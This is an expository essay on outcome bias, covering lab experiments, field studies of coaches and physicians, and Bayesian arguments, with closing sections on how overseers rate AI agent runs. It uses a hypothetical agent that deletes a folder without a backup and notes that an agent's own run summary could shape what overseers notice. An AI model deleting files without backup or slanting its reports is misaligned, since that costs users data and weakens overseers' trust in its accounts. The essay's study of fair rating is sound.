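Martin and Cushman suggest that punishing people for accidents tends to teach them to take more care, and that the urge to punish carries over to situations like the dice game, where there's nothing to learn. On this view, people overextend a rule about how to respond to harm, not one about what harm reveals. The results fit this view, but the experiment didn't test where the pattern comes from. Responders may also have resented the unequal split. Cushman and others tested that in 2009 with a version in which the roller had no choice of dice. People still punished selfish results, but less than when the roller had some control, so resentment is probably part of the explanation.

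In other cases, people do seem to infer competence from outcomes. The students in Baron and Hershey's study, for example, expected physicians with better outcomes to be more competent in future. Perhaps people rely on results when they have little else to go on, and a physician's competence is harder to judge than a choice between two dice.

### Lucky people, and what others would have done

One possible explanation is that people think of luck as a personal trait, so they expect a lucky person to stay lucky. Baron and Hershey's card experiment offers some support, since some students trusted a classmate more after two wins and less after two losses. But students who explained their answers by saying it was all luck could have meant that luck should count for nothing or that it should count for a lot. In the dice game, few people dropped an unlucky roller, though anyone who believed in lucky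 rollers would have had good reason to. A better test would ask people to predict the next result for the same person and for a stranger facing the same odds. If people see luck as a personal trait, the two predictions should differ.

Outcomes may also change judgments by changing beliefs about what most people would have done. Fischhoff's work gives this some indirect support, because his students overestimated what others had known once they knew the ending. Someone who thinks that everyone could see the flood coming will probably also think that most farmers would have put up barriers, and that this one was unusually careless. The judgment that the mother "should have believed" an accident was likely may contain the same comparison. But Kneer and Machery didn't ask what other mothers would have done, so it isn't clear whether beliefs about what others would have done add anything to the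 effect of hindsight or are just another result of it.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

How much an outcome changes people's judgments depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong or permissible mainly by what the person who acted believed and wanted, while their judgments of blame and punishment also depend on whether that person caused harm. Later experiments confirm that outcomes affect judgments of punishment most. In one study from *They should have known better*, 341 people judged a driver, and the outcome had a slight effect on blame and wrongness but a substantial one on punishment.

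Cushman's *Crime and punishment* groups blame with punishment, but Kneer and Machery found that judgments of blame are more like judgments of wrongness. Cushman pointed out to them that he had asked about "blame", while they had asked whether someone was "blameworthy". If such similar words can produce different results, small changes to a rating form could matter too.

Reading both endings also reduces the effect. The table gives d for three stories, first when each person read one ending and then when each person read both.

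| Story | Endings each person read | Participants | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | One | 196 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Bath | Both | 95 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Lead paint | One | 254 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| Lead paint | Both | 320 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Flood | One | 169 | not asked | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Flood | Both | 84 | not asked | 0.49 | 0.63 |

(For the lead paint story with both endings, Kneer and Machery give slightly different values in their discussion.)

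Effect sizes from these two designs aren't strictly comparable, so the share of people who gave both characters the same rating is more informative. In the bath story, 89% did so for wrongness and 87% for blame, but only 64% for punishment. In the lead paint story, the shares were 89%, 83% and 55%. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't believe luck affects blame, and that their ratings of a single case are errors by their own standards. They compare these errors to misreading a grammatical sentence that has a misleading start. On that view there is hardly any puzzle of moral luck, because few people hold both of the conflicting beliefs.

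The layout may have encouraged equal ratings, because the questions named both mothers in one sentence ("How wrong were Anna and Beth…") and some people may have given equal answers to look consistent. But the researchers got similar results when they described one toymaker and asked people to imagine two endings. They also asked 121 people, none of whom had read a story, about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind but get different results by chance. About three quarters agreed that the two should get the same judgment for wrongness, blame and permissibility, and just over half agreed for punishment.

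In the 2023 bypass replication, by contrast, most people said that one should consider the outcome. Much of the disagreement may come from the wording, since only the question about chance specified that nothing else differed.

Baron and Hershey's students still favoured the successful decisions after reading both endings, but they read the two versions as separate cases rather than side by side. Reading both endings seems to reduce outcome bias most when people can see that only the outcome differs.

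These experiments mostly compare harm with no harm, so the effect of severity is less clear. The flood kills three people and the speeding driver injures one, yet the outcome affected punishment more for the speeding driver. This is weak evidence about severity because the stories differ in so many other ways. A proper test would keep the decision the same and vary only the amount of harm.

In the bypass studies, the outcome affected judgments of the physician's decision more than judgments of the patient's, which is some evidence that the decision maker's role matters. This would make sense if people expect more foresight from professionals, but the objection that the choice belonged to the patient may explain part of the difference.

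### Rating a record of finished work

An overseer who reads the record of one finished run, such as a surgeon's notes or an AI agent's trajectory, sees only one outcome, like a participant who reads a story with one ending. The best-supported causes of outcome bias therefore predict a larger effect on the overseer than experiments found when participants compared the endings side by side. This prediction is an analogy from stories about people.

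If hindsight is at work, a rater who knows that a run failed will see warnings in lines of the record that looked ordinary at the time, and will think the agent should have noticed them. In the deleted-folder example, an old date in the file listing looks like a warning if the folder held the invoices, and like a sign that it was safe to delete if the folder was junk. The rater may also rely less on the record. In two of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who knew the ending said they had relied less on the passage than those who didn't know it. Telling raters to ignore the result probably won't be enough, since his students couldn't reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the ending.

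Comparing two attempts at the same task resembles the side-by-side design, except that the attempts usually differ in their steps as well as their results, so the rater can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to luck. When one attempt ends well and the other badly, the rater can easily find something in the steps that seems to explain why.

The influence of outcomes may also depend on the purpose of the rating. In the dice game, people considered the result when rewarding or punishing a partner, but mostly ignored it when deciding whether to keep one. Overseers do both, since they give ratings that training turns into rewards and choose which agent to use. If they behave the same way, results will distort the ratings used for training more than the choice between agents. But judging the quality of a decision isn't quite the same as either task, and the bypass replication found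 a larger outcome effect for quality than Kneer and Machery found for wrongness. Asking about quality instead of reward may therefore not reduce the bias much.

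## Does the bias appear when money, jobs or patients are at stake?

People who rate strangers in stories might judge better if mistakes cost them money, or if judging were part of their job. Economists have tested the first idea in the laboratory, where they can ensure that the outcome carries no information about the quality of the decision. Other researchers have studied coaches, football writers and physicians. Most of these studies find that outcomes affect judgments, but in the field it is harder to be sure that this is a bias, because judges can sometimes learn something about the decision from its result.

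### Paying to punish bad luck

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, had students play a dice game in pairs. One student, the principal, started with $7 and won another $6 if a simulated six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She began with one winning number. The other student, the agent, started with $13 and could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. Each number he bought raised her expected winnings by a dollar, so his purchases show how much he was willing to do for her. She always saw how many he had bought, and could then cut his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar cut.

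The students first had to pass a quiz on the rules. The computer gave them a new anonymous partner in each of 13 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation. One round picked at random determined their pay.

In one version of the game, principals saw the roll before they decided on a punishment. They took about $1.50 from the agent on average after a loss and about 50 cents after a win. Part of that gap is fair, since agents who had bought more numbers won more often. But among agents who had bought equally many numbers, a win still reduced the punishment by 67 cents. Each extra number bought reduced it by 36 cents, so a win helped an agent almost as much as buying two more numbers.

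The principals could not have learned anything about the agent from the roll, because they already knew what he had bought and the die decided the rest. The only doubt is whether their punishments reflect how they judged him. A principal who has just lost may punish the agent out of disappointment, or to narrow the gap between his earnings and hers.

Brownback and Kuhn therefore also had 99 people recruited online decide the punishments. They each had $3.50 of their own and paid 10 cents for each dollar they took away. They took 28 cents less after a win and 20 cents less for each extra number, so a win reduced the punishment by the same amount as 1.4 extra numbers. They lost nothing when the principal lost, so disappointment can't explain their behaviour. They were also poorer than both players whatever happened, so envy of the agent would not depend on the roll.

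Another 100 people saw one of an agent's 13 rounds and guessed how many numbers he had bought on average across all 13, earning a dollar if they came within 0.1. Their guesses rose by 0.46 for each number he had bought in that round and by 0.16 if the principal had won. People took the principal's luck as a sign that the agent was more generous, and Brownback and Kuhn propose this as a cause of the bias.

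Inferred character was probably a minor reason that luck affected punishment. In the guesses, a win counted for about a third of a number, compared with 1.4 numbers in the third parties' punishments. If third parties had punished agents only for the character they inferred, luck would have mattered roughly a quarter as much as it did. That fits the earlier dice game, in which people fined partners for bad rolls but mostly didn't drop them.

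### Who decides what the judge sees

Brownback and Kuhn also varied who controlled the information about the roll. The table shows how much the average punishment changed for each extra number the agent bought and for a win.

| Who punished | When they saw the roll | Each extra number | A win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Before punishing | −$0.36 | −$0.67 |
| Principals | After punishing | −$0.57 | about 0 |
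| Principals | Before, if they chose to look | −$0.07 | −$0.29 |
| Principals | Before, if the agent showed it | −$0.35 | −$0.44 if shown, compared with a hidden win |
| Third parties | Before punishing | −$0.20 | −$0.28 |

Punishments were 58% more responsive to the agent's effort when principals didn't know the roll (57 cents against 36), though the paper's introduction describes them as twice as responsive. The difference is only marginally reliable, with a p-value of 0.08, or 0.13 under a more cautious calculation.

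In the third version, principals saw the agent's purchases and could then see the roll before they decided. Depending on a random draw, looking cost them 25 cents, cost nothing, or earned them 25 cents. They would learn the result at the end of the round anyway, so the only reason to wait was to keep it from influencing their decision. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid to look. Only 70% looked when doing so earned them money, which is hard to explain.

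Principals looked at the result most often when the agent had bought no numbers or all four, the cases that should have been easiest to judge. Brownback and Kuhn suspect that the principals wanted the result to justify being harsh or lenient. Under this arrangement, punishment hardly depended on the agent's purchases.

The agents handled the information much better. In the fourth version, the agent saw the roll first and decided whether to show it to the principal, with the same three prices. Agents showed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. When showing the roll cost money, 64% paid to show a win. When showing it earned 25 cents, 40% gave up the money to keep a loss hidden. Principals didn't know that the agent was choosing. They punished less when they saw a win, but seeing a loss made no reliable difference, perhaps because they assumed a loss when they saw nothing.

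An AI agent that writes the closing summary of its own run also influences what its overseer notices, but this is only an analogy. The dice game is not evidence that AI agents do anything similar.

One weakness of the game is that principals may have lumped together two kinds of loss, one where the die landed on a number the agent could have bought and one where it landed on the only number that always lost. Brownback (2023), in *Outcome bias*, registered a follow-up experiment to test this. It uses an eight-sided die. The principal always wins on 1 and 2 and always loses on 7 and 8, and the agent can pay to make 3 to 6 winning numbers. Some pairs see all eight numbers as a single roll. For the others, the four numbers the agent can affect appear on one side of the screen and the four he can't on the other, and the computer announces the side first. If principals still punish agents for a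 7 or an 8 when the screen shows that the agent couldn't have changed the result, confusion about what the agent controlled is not the cause.

The original plan was for 160 participants. In July 2025 Brownback added 240 third parties, who would also choose agents for unrelated tasks after seeing how lucky those agents had been. The registry entry, last updated that month, lists the trial as completed but the intervention as not completed. It lists no paper or public data. The only figures are from pilots, and the main one, an outcome effect on punishment of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.25, is too imprecise to be conclusive.

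### Investing someone else's money

A laboratory experiment in Tilburg, the Netherlands, used investments instead of dice. The 134 students worked in fixed pairs for five rounds. The agent divided 100 points belonging to the principal between a safe asset, which kept its value, and a risky one, which had a one-third chance of returning 3.5 times the stake and otherwise returned nothing. The principal could reward the agent with up to 100 points of her own. She knew the odds and how he had divided the points, so again she could learn nothing more about his decision from the result.

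Half of the principals chose the reward before they learned whether the risky asset had succeeded. They gave an average of 18.7 points in rounds when it succeeded and 18.9 when it failed. The other half chose after learning the result, and gave an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure.

The first group provides a baseline, which the bypass studies lacked. Success added about 10 points to that baseline and failure took away about 8, so credit for good luck was at least as large as blame for bad luck. The comparison is a little rough because agents in the two groups may have invested differently.

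The reward after a failure did not shrink as the loss grew, as it should have if principals were simply more generous after making money. In a second experiment, which removed motives of fairness between the two players, evaluators who had strongly disliked an investment at first became satisfied with it once it succeeded. In a third, principals told the agent how much to invest. They were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost.

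### Coaches, players and football writers

Sport gives researchers thousands of decisions with money and careers at stake, but they can't give a coach all the facts. The best field studies instead look for pairs of outcomes that have different labels but reveal almost the same information.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared basketball games that a team narrowly won with games it narrowly lost. A coach can learn something about his players from a 20-point defeat, but he learns almost the same from losing by one point as from winning by one. So if coaches were learning only from the score, their reactions should change gradually with the margin, without a jump between narrow losses and narrow wins.

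*The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the study's researchers, reports that NBA coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, based on more than 20,000 games. They did this even when their team had been expected to lose. Lefgren and colleagues had found the same pattern in professional American football in a 2011 working paper. Meier, Flepp and Franck confirmed the basketball result in *Replication*, the only replication of the study that FORRT lists.

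The changes seem to do harm. The researchers estimate that overreacting causes a team to lose about one extra game per season, according to their university's news site, BYU News. The article also reports that coaches are too complacent after narrow wins, particularly in games they should have won easily.

Because the narrow result carries so little information, the jump is good evidence that somebody is biased, but it may not be the coach. An owner or a crowd may demand changes after a defeat, and *The Blame Game* discusses a coach whom the Phoenix Suns dismissed after three losses. A coach who expects this may change the line-up to protect his job even if he thinks the old one was fine. The change would still be an effect of outcome bias, but the bias would be the owner's or the crowd's.

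*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) makes the same comparison for coaches' ratings of individual professional football players. After narrow losses, coaches lowered the ratings sharply, and player turnover tripled. A narrow team result is even weaker evidence about one player than about the team, so this looks like a bias too, and it affects people's jobs. The bias was greater when the objective measures used in a coach's rating left out more of what a player does.

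In association football, a shot that hits the goal frame may go in or bounce out by chance. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares shots that went in off the frame with shots from similar positions that bounced out. The sample had more than 13,000 such shots, according to Gauriot and Page's article in The Conversation. Players whose shot went in got higher ratings from journalists and fans, and their coaches gave them significantly more playing time in the next match. The University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page works, reports that the lucky and unlucky players did not differ significantly in average performance. Players benefited most when the goal was critical to the result and when they weren't yet established in the team.

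The playing-time result is more convincing than the result for journalists' ratings. A journalist might reasonably credit a player for a goal, even a lucky one, because it contributed to the score. But a coach choosing next week's team needs to predict how well someone will play, and which way a ball bounced off the post is almost no help with that.

Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez, in *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, studied football matches decided by penalty shoot-outs because earlier research suggests that who wins the shoot-out is unrelated to how well the teams played before it. They found that players on the winning side got higher ratings for the match. A penalty taker's rating could properly include his kick, but the shoot-out carries no information about the performance of a teammate who didn't take one.

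Brownback and Kuhn also cite evidence that boards punish competent chief executives for market shocks, and that voters remove politicians from office over economic conditions the politicians didn't cause. These cases are harder to interpret. Voters see only a small part of what a governor does and may have trouble telling whether policy caused a bad year. People also tend to underestimate how much chance contributes to success and failure, according to a series of experiments in Hong and Henrich's *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026).

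### Physicians reviewing physicians

The best-known medical test comes from a project in which American anaesthetists reviewed closed malpractice claims to find out what causes injuries. The project relied on reviewers' opinions of whether the care had been adequate, and its leaders worried that a bad injury might bias those opinions.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, covering eight types of complication. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, so that a patient who had recovered now suffered permanent harm, or the reverse. Then 112 practising anaesthetists judged the care, each seeing only one version of a case.

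When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, the share rose by 28 points. Cheney later presented the experiment as a lesson about reviewer bias, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's meeting report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

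These reviewers were experts, but they had less information than the students who read about the bypass operation. A short case summary omits details such as how long a patient went without enough oxygen. A permanent injury suggests that it was longer, so somebody may have been slow to notice. Some of the 30-point shift could therefore be a sensible inference about missing facts. It seems unlikely that all of it is, since the same events could plausibly have caused the injury in either version, but we can't tell from the study how much.

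A survey of community physicians in the United States found much less outcome bias. The physicians read malpractice cases, with key quotes from expert witnesses on both sides, and judged whether a primary care physician should have referred the patient to a specialist. Their answers depended substantially on how the patient had presented but very little on the patient's outcome.

The survey asked about one specific action instead of care in general, and the physicians had read arguments for and against it. Either of these might have reduced the outcome's influence. General practitioners may also have firmer views on referral than anaesthetists have on managing rare complications. Both studies involved real professionals and real cases, but the judgments had no consequences for a real patient or defendant, so neither study tests the bias under high stakes as the basketball study does.

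### How people behave when results decide their reward

If judges reward results, the people they judge have less reason to make an effort, because effort only partly determines the result. Rubin and Sheremeta (2015) measured this drop in effort in *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks*.

In each round of the game, the principal offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 0 to 14. The agent kept the wage whatever effort he chose. An effort of e cost him e²/2 and earned the principal 10e. She could then give him a bonus or penalty of up to 5 units. Each unit cost her 1 and raised or lowered his earnings by 10. The first version worked exactly this way. In the second, the computer added a random number from −2 to 2 to the agent's effort before calculating the principal's earnings, and she saw both the effort and the random number. The third also added a random number, but she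 saw only the total. Each version had 72 students.

Average effort was 6.40 without the random number and 4.69 with it. It was also 4.69 when principals saw only the total, so letting them see exactly what the agent had done did not increase effort. Wages were also lower when chance was involved.

Principals who could see the random number still let it affect the bonus. When agents had done less than the principal asked, the average adjustment was −1.11 after a negative number, −0.55 after a zero and −0.32 after a positive one. Bad luck seems to have lowered bonuses more than good luck raised them, though only the difference between the negative and positive cases is statistically reliable. The investment game showed a slight tilt the other way, towards credit.

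The bonuses show why effort might fall. Without chance, each extra unit of effort raised the adjustment by about 0.38 units, which was worth 3.8 to the agent. With chance, it raised the adjustment by about 0.23, worth 2.3. The cost of one more unit of effort is roughly e, so an agent who cared only about the adjustment would stop at an effort of about 3.8 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. Agents did more than that in both cases, partly in return for their wages. But the difference of 1.5 is close to the actual fall of 1.71. (Rubin and Sheremeta don't make this calculation. They explain the fall by the cost of effort, which makes it dearer to offset bad luck than it is cheap to coast on good luck.)

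Brownback and Kuhn found that punishment in their dice game increased agents' effort when they deserved it and reduced it when they had already done everything they could. An agent who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more in the next round for each dollar he had lost to punishment. An agent who had bought all four and was still punished a dollar bought about 0.2 fewer. The game can't show whether agents slack off when they expect a biased judge, because Brownback and Kuhn didn't tell them whether the principal would see the roll first.

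People may also change which risks they take. Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, argue that people expect to feel better about a decision if it is followed by success, and choose accordingly. In their first experiment, 403 people imagined holding tickets in a raffle for a $200 gift card and paying $10 for ten more of the 100 tickets. Some started with 60 tickets and won, while others started with 30 and lost. The winning number was 50 in both cases, so the extra tickets didn't affect the result. The purchase was equally good for both groups, because it raised the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, worth $20, but people thought better of it when they had won.

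Lewis and Simmons express the effect on choices in a simple formula:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (increase in expected winnings) + w × (final expected winnings)

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that people give to how things will probably turn out. Someone with w = 0 pays only for the improvement. Suppose w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% is then worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. Raising it from 10% to 20% is worth only 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20, although the improvement is $1 in both cases.

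People in the later experiments preferred to improve chances that were already good, including when real rewards depended on their choice. The more outcome bias they expected to feel, the stronger this preference was. They also preferred a 1-percentage-point improvement in the chance of winning $100 to a 10-percentage-point improvement in the chance of winning $10.

These experiments concern how people expect to feel about their own decisions. Lewis and Simmons didn't test whether people behave the same way when they answer to a boss or a client, but it would be natural for such people to put effort into projects that will probably succeed anyway and neglect long shots that need it just as much. Brownback and Kuhn expect something similar of financial advisers, who have a reason to choose safer investments than their clients would want because clients tend to sue only after bad luck.

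## When is an outcome fair evidence about the decision?

People who judge by results often have a good reason: they didn't see how the work was done, and the result is evidence about it. Suppose that half the agents who do a certain job are careful and half are careless. Careful agents succeed 80% of the time, and careless ones 50%. An employer hires one at random, sees nothing of the work, and learns that the job failed. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, gives

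P(careful | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

If the job had succeeded, the employer should have become more confident instead:

P(careful | success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

An employer who thought no worse of the agent after the failure would be ignoring evidence. But an employer who had watched the whole job and knew the agent was careful would stay 100% sure of its care whatever the outcome. Most judges are somewhere in between. If the employer had seen enough to be 95% sure, a failure should lower that to 88%, and a success should raise it to 97%.

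Whether a judgment shows outcome bias therefore depends on how far the outcome moves it. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) say in a footnote to *Looking back on the London Olympics* that "bias" is the right word only to the degree that people give the outcome undue weight. Lefgren and colleagues, who studied the basketball coaches, model outcome bias as distorted Bayesian updating. An employer who saw only the outcome and lowers an estimate from 50% to 29% has made no mistake, but one who lowers it to 10% has overreacted.

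### What Baron and Hershey allowed

Baron and Hershey list several fair uses of outcomes in judging decisions. An outcome can help a judge infer what the decision maker knew. If a judge knows only that things went badly, as after a space shuttle accident, a bad decision is a reasonable first guess. Baron and Hershey point out that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well.

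Outcomes can also help people make the next decision, as the first draw from the mystery deck could in the card experiment. The lesson applies only to later choices of the same kind and doesn't make the original choice better or worse.

Punishment may reasonably depend on the harm done, because it is usually hard to find out what a person knew, and severe harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Baron and Hershey add that punishing by results may set a clearer precedent for others even when the judge knows what the person knew.

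They also say that outcomes deserve particular weight when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. For example, a physician who leaves a warning sign out of the notes can't easily hide the patient's death.

Overusing results is ordinarily fairly harmless, in their view, unless a severe punishment or an important choice depends on the verdict.

### The exchange with Lipshitz

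Four years after their experiments, Hershey and Baron argued in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) that some studies of judging by results had failed to show that it is a bias. Their central claim, as quoted in Sanchirico's law article *Finding Error* (2003), is that whenever the decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge, the outcome "can be a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality".

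Raanan Lipshitz, whose 1989 study of Israeli officers was probably one of their targets, wrote the reply. In his case, where a soldier disobeyed orders, readers might suppose that the soldier saw things on the spot that the written case leaves out, and take the soldier's success as a sign that he had read the situation correctly. If so, they had some reason to rate the successful decisions higher.

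Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that the criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes streets wet, a wet street must mean it has rained. Here the argument would presumably be that careless decisions tend to end badly, so a decision that ended badly was probably careless.

Inferring carelessness from a failure is a fallacy only when the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If half of all agents are careless, a failure raises the probability that an agent is careless to 71%, so "probably careless" is right. If only 5% are careless, a failure raises it to about 12%, so "probably careless" is wrong, although the failure is still evidence. Lipshitz's objection applies to a judge who concludes from a bad result alone that the decision was bad, but Hershey and Baron claimed only that results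 are an imperfect indicator.

Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That seems right, because an army that rewards lucky officers and condemns unlucky ones will shape how its officers behave, whether or not its judgments are reasonable. Hershey and Baron responded in the same volume of the journal and, according to Sanchirico, repeated their position.

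The dispute is fairly narrow, since both sides could accept that people use outcomes to judge decisions and that they sometimes should. It has continued in accounting, where *The outcome effect* (2013) reviews how far the effect is a bias and whether researchers need to settle that question. Mertins, Salbador and Long, who wrote the review, want to know how evaluators can use the relevant information in an outcome without misusing the rest.

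### What the other person was in a position to know

Sanchirico gives the most developed defence of using outcomes as evidence, for courts that must decide what a defendant knew or should have known. He argues that it is rational to use the outcome if the defendant may have been in a position to know the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything she knew. An accident would prove that an omniscient defendant had known it was coming. The same reasoning applies more weakly to a manufacturer, because an accident makes it more likely that the product was dangerous, and if it was, the company that designed and tested it is more likely to have known.

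He illustrates this with two urns, one holding 75 red balls and 25 black ones, the other the reverse. A coin toss decides which urn the experimenter uses. Group 1 watches the experimenter draw one ball and put it back. Group 2 knows that this happened but not which colour came up, so it should think Group 1 was equally likely to have seen red or black.

The experimenter then draws a second ball in front of everybody, and it is red. The chance that this is the mostly red urn rises to 75%, and the chance that Group 1 had earlier seen a red ball rises to

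0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The second draw can't have changed what Group 1 saw, but it is still evidence of what Group 1 saw. In Sanchirico's comparison, the second, public draw is the microwave oven that blew up in the plaintiff's flat, and Group 1's private draw is what happened in the manufacturer's testing laboratory. If Group 1 could report its ball and everyone trusted the report, the second draw would add nothing.

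He suggests the same reasoning for police searches, citing a 1998 paper by Kelman, Fallas and Folger. Finding contraband is some evidence that the officers had good grounds for suspicion, because they may have relied on small signs that are hard to describe in court. Lawyers have mostly overlooked this use of outcomes. Sanchirico counted about 120 legal articles on hindsight bias and juries, but in the literature applying the bias to law he found only two references to the fair use of outcomes, both in footnotes, although Baron had told him that psychologists did acknowledge it. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* similarly argues that courts and scholars have concentrated on keeping outcomes away from jurors, although a bad outcome can be evidence of bad decision making.

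Sanchirico thinks some experiments have exaggerated the bias for this reason. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, participants judged whether a city should have paid an operator to watch a drawbridge for debris in winter. The operator was worth paying for if the chance of flood damage was above 10%. Fewer than a quarter of those who didn't know the outcome thought the risk was that high, while well over half of those who knew about a flood held the city responsible. But the city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so participants could reasonably assume that it knew more than they did.

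He has similar doubts about the 1988 experiments. Students might have imagined that the physician noticed something about the individual patient, or that the classmate in the card game understood probability better than they did. These doubts are reasonable, but they can't explain the results for the roulette gambles, to which Sanchirico raises no objection. Nobody could have had inside knowledge about roulette, and the outcome still changed the ratings.

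His point about policy is harder to answer. Jurors may give too little weight to the fair inference, while hindsight bias pushes their judgments in the direction that inference should. The two errors could then partly cancel out, and correcting only the bias would make verdicts worse. Whether this happens in real trials is unknown, because researchers have tried to exclude the fair inference from their experiments instead of measuring it.

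Some philosophers go further and argue that an outcome can matter even when the judge has all the evidence that the decision maker had. A radiologist who reviews an old scan may underestimate how strongly it pointed to cancer, and learning that the patient had cancer gives her reason to suspect that she has underestimated it. This argument is a good defence of people who had to work out the odds from an ambiguous description, as Fischhoff's students did, but a poor defence of people who read that the risk was 8%, because they had nothing left to interpret.

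### Paying for luck on purpose

Rewarding good luck can be sensible even when everyone knows it was luck. Economists study this under moral hazard, where a person takes too much risk or too little care because someone else bears the consequences. The forum post *Don’t punish yourself for bad luck* explains the textbook case of a worker whose effort the employer can't see.

Suppose the worker succeeds 80% of the time if she is careful and 50% if she isn't, and that being careful costs her effort worth $30. With a fixed wage, she has no financial reason to be careful. A bonus for success gives her one, because care raises her chance of earning it by 30 percentage points. For the bonus to be worth the effort,

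0.3 × bonus > $30, so the bonus must be more than $100.

An employer who offers $110 can therefore expect her to be careful. One job in five will still fail, and she will lose the bonus through bad luck alone. The employer has no reason to think she was careless, since the contract made carelessness unprofitable. But an employer who can't see who was careful could protect unlucky workers only by paying the bonus after every failure, and then workers would have no reason to take care.

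Most people dislike uncertain pay, so under this arrangement the employer has to offer more on average than it would with a fixed wage. If it could see the worker's effort, it would do better to pay for the effort and bear the risk itself.

In the 1979 paper *Moral Hazard and Observability*, the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which measures a contract of this kind should use. Under his informativeness principle, a measure is worth including if it provides information about the worker's actions that the other measures don't. For example, a salesperson's pay might reasonably depend on her colleagues' sales in the same market, although she can't control them, because they help to show whether a bad month was her fault or the market's.

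The principle also implies that an employer who can see exactly what the worker did should ignore the result, because tying pay to it only adds risk. This reasoning doesn't justify the punishments in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, where principals saw exactly how many winning numbers the agent had bought and still punished bad rolls. It also doesn't justify punishing someone for an unlucky result if nobody had told them that results would count, because the threat can only encourage care if the worker knows about it beforehand.

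### Three questions that people confuse

The arguments for judging by results apply to different questions. In the bypass case, someone might ask whether the decision to operate was good, whether the physician is good, or whether the physician should be rewarded when the patient lives.

When all the facts are known, the patient's death has no bearing on whether the decision was good.

One death shows very little about whether the physician is good, but if 30 of her 100 bypass patients died, a hospital should suspect that she chooses the wrong patients or that the 8% risk estimate is wrong. In the opening example, an agent who succeeds in 8 jobs out of 10 has about an 87% chance of being careful, and one who succeeds in 5 out of 10 has about a 10% chance. A commenter on the forum post recommends rewarding results because luck evens out over enough repetitions.

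Whether to reward the result is a question about incentives. A hospital that can't observe how carefully its physicians choose patients might decide in advance to pay them for good survival rates, without believing that an unlucky physician had made a mistake.

Researchers can mix up these questions too. Blank and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics. They analysed answers from 282 people, who rated how well the Games had gone and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London had been. People who rated the Games higher also tended to rate the decision higher (r = 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany).

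This correlation alone doesn't show a bias. The respondents knew much less than the committee, so for them the success of the Games was some evidence that the committee had judged London well. The rating of the decision also combined statements about the process, such as whether the committee had considered all the relevant information, with the statement that "overall, it was a good decision". Someone who enjoyed the Games might agree with that statement and mean only that they were glad London hosted them. Blank and colleagues say future research should separate judgments of a decision as a whole from judgments of how people made it.

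### A test, applied to an AI agent

Someone who has changed their mind about a decision after learning the result can ask:

1. Am I judging the decision, the decision maker, or whether to reward the result?
2. If I am judging the decision, what might the decision maker have known that I can't see? If I can't think of anything, and the evidence needs no interpretation, the result shouldn't matter.
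3. How much more likely was this result if my guess about the hidden knowledge is true than if it is false?
4. Did I change my mind by more than that?

The arguments behind these questions concern physicians, defendants and employees, so applying them to AI agents is reasoning by analogy. Take the agent that deleted an old folder without a backup. The overseer can see its commands and the file listing but not all of its reasoning. Perhaps the agent recognised the folder as one that a program rebuilds automatically, in which case deleting it was safe. Perhaps it was guessing, in which case 19 out of 20 such folders are junk. Suppose that, before learning the result, the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent recognised the folder. If the deletion turns out to be harmless, the chance becomes

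0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 31%

If the folder turns out to hold the only copy of the invoices, the chance that the deletion was well founded falls to zero. Suppose the overseer would rate a well-founded deletion 8 out of 10 and a guess 3. With a 30% chance before the result that the deletion was well founded, the fair rating is 4.5. A harmless result raises the chance to 31% and the fair rating to 4.55, while a disaster lowers the fair rating to 3. An overseer who gives the harmless run an 8, or even a 6, is rewarding luck unless they have another reason to think the agent knew what it was doing. After a disaster, it is fair to lower the rating to 3 but no further, because the deletion was no worse than a guess.

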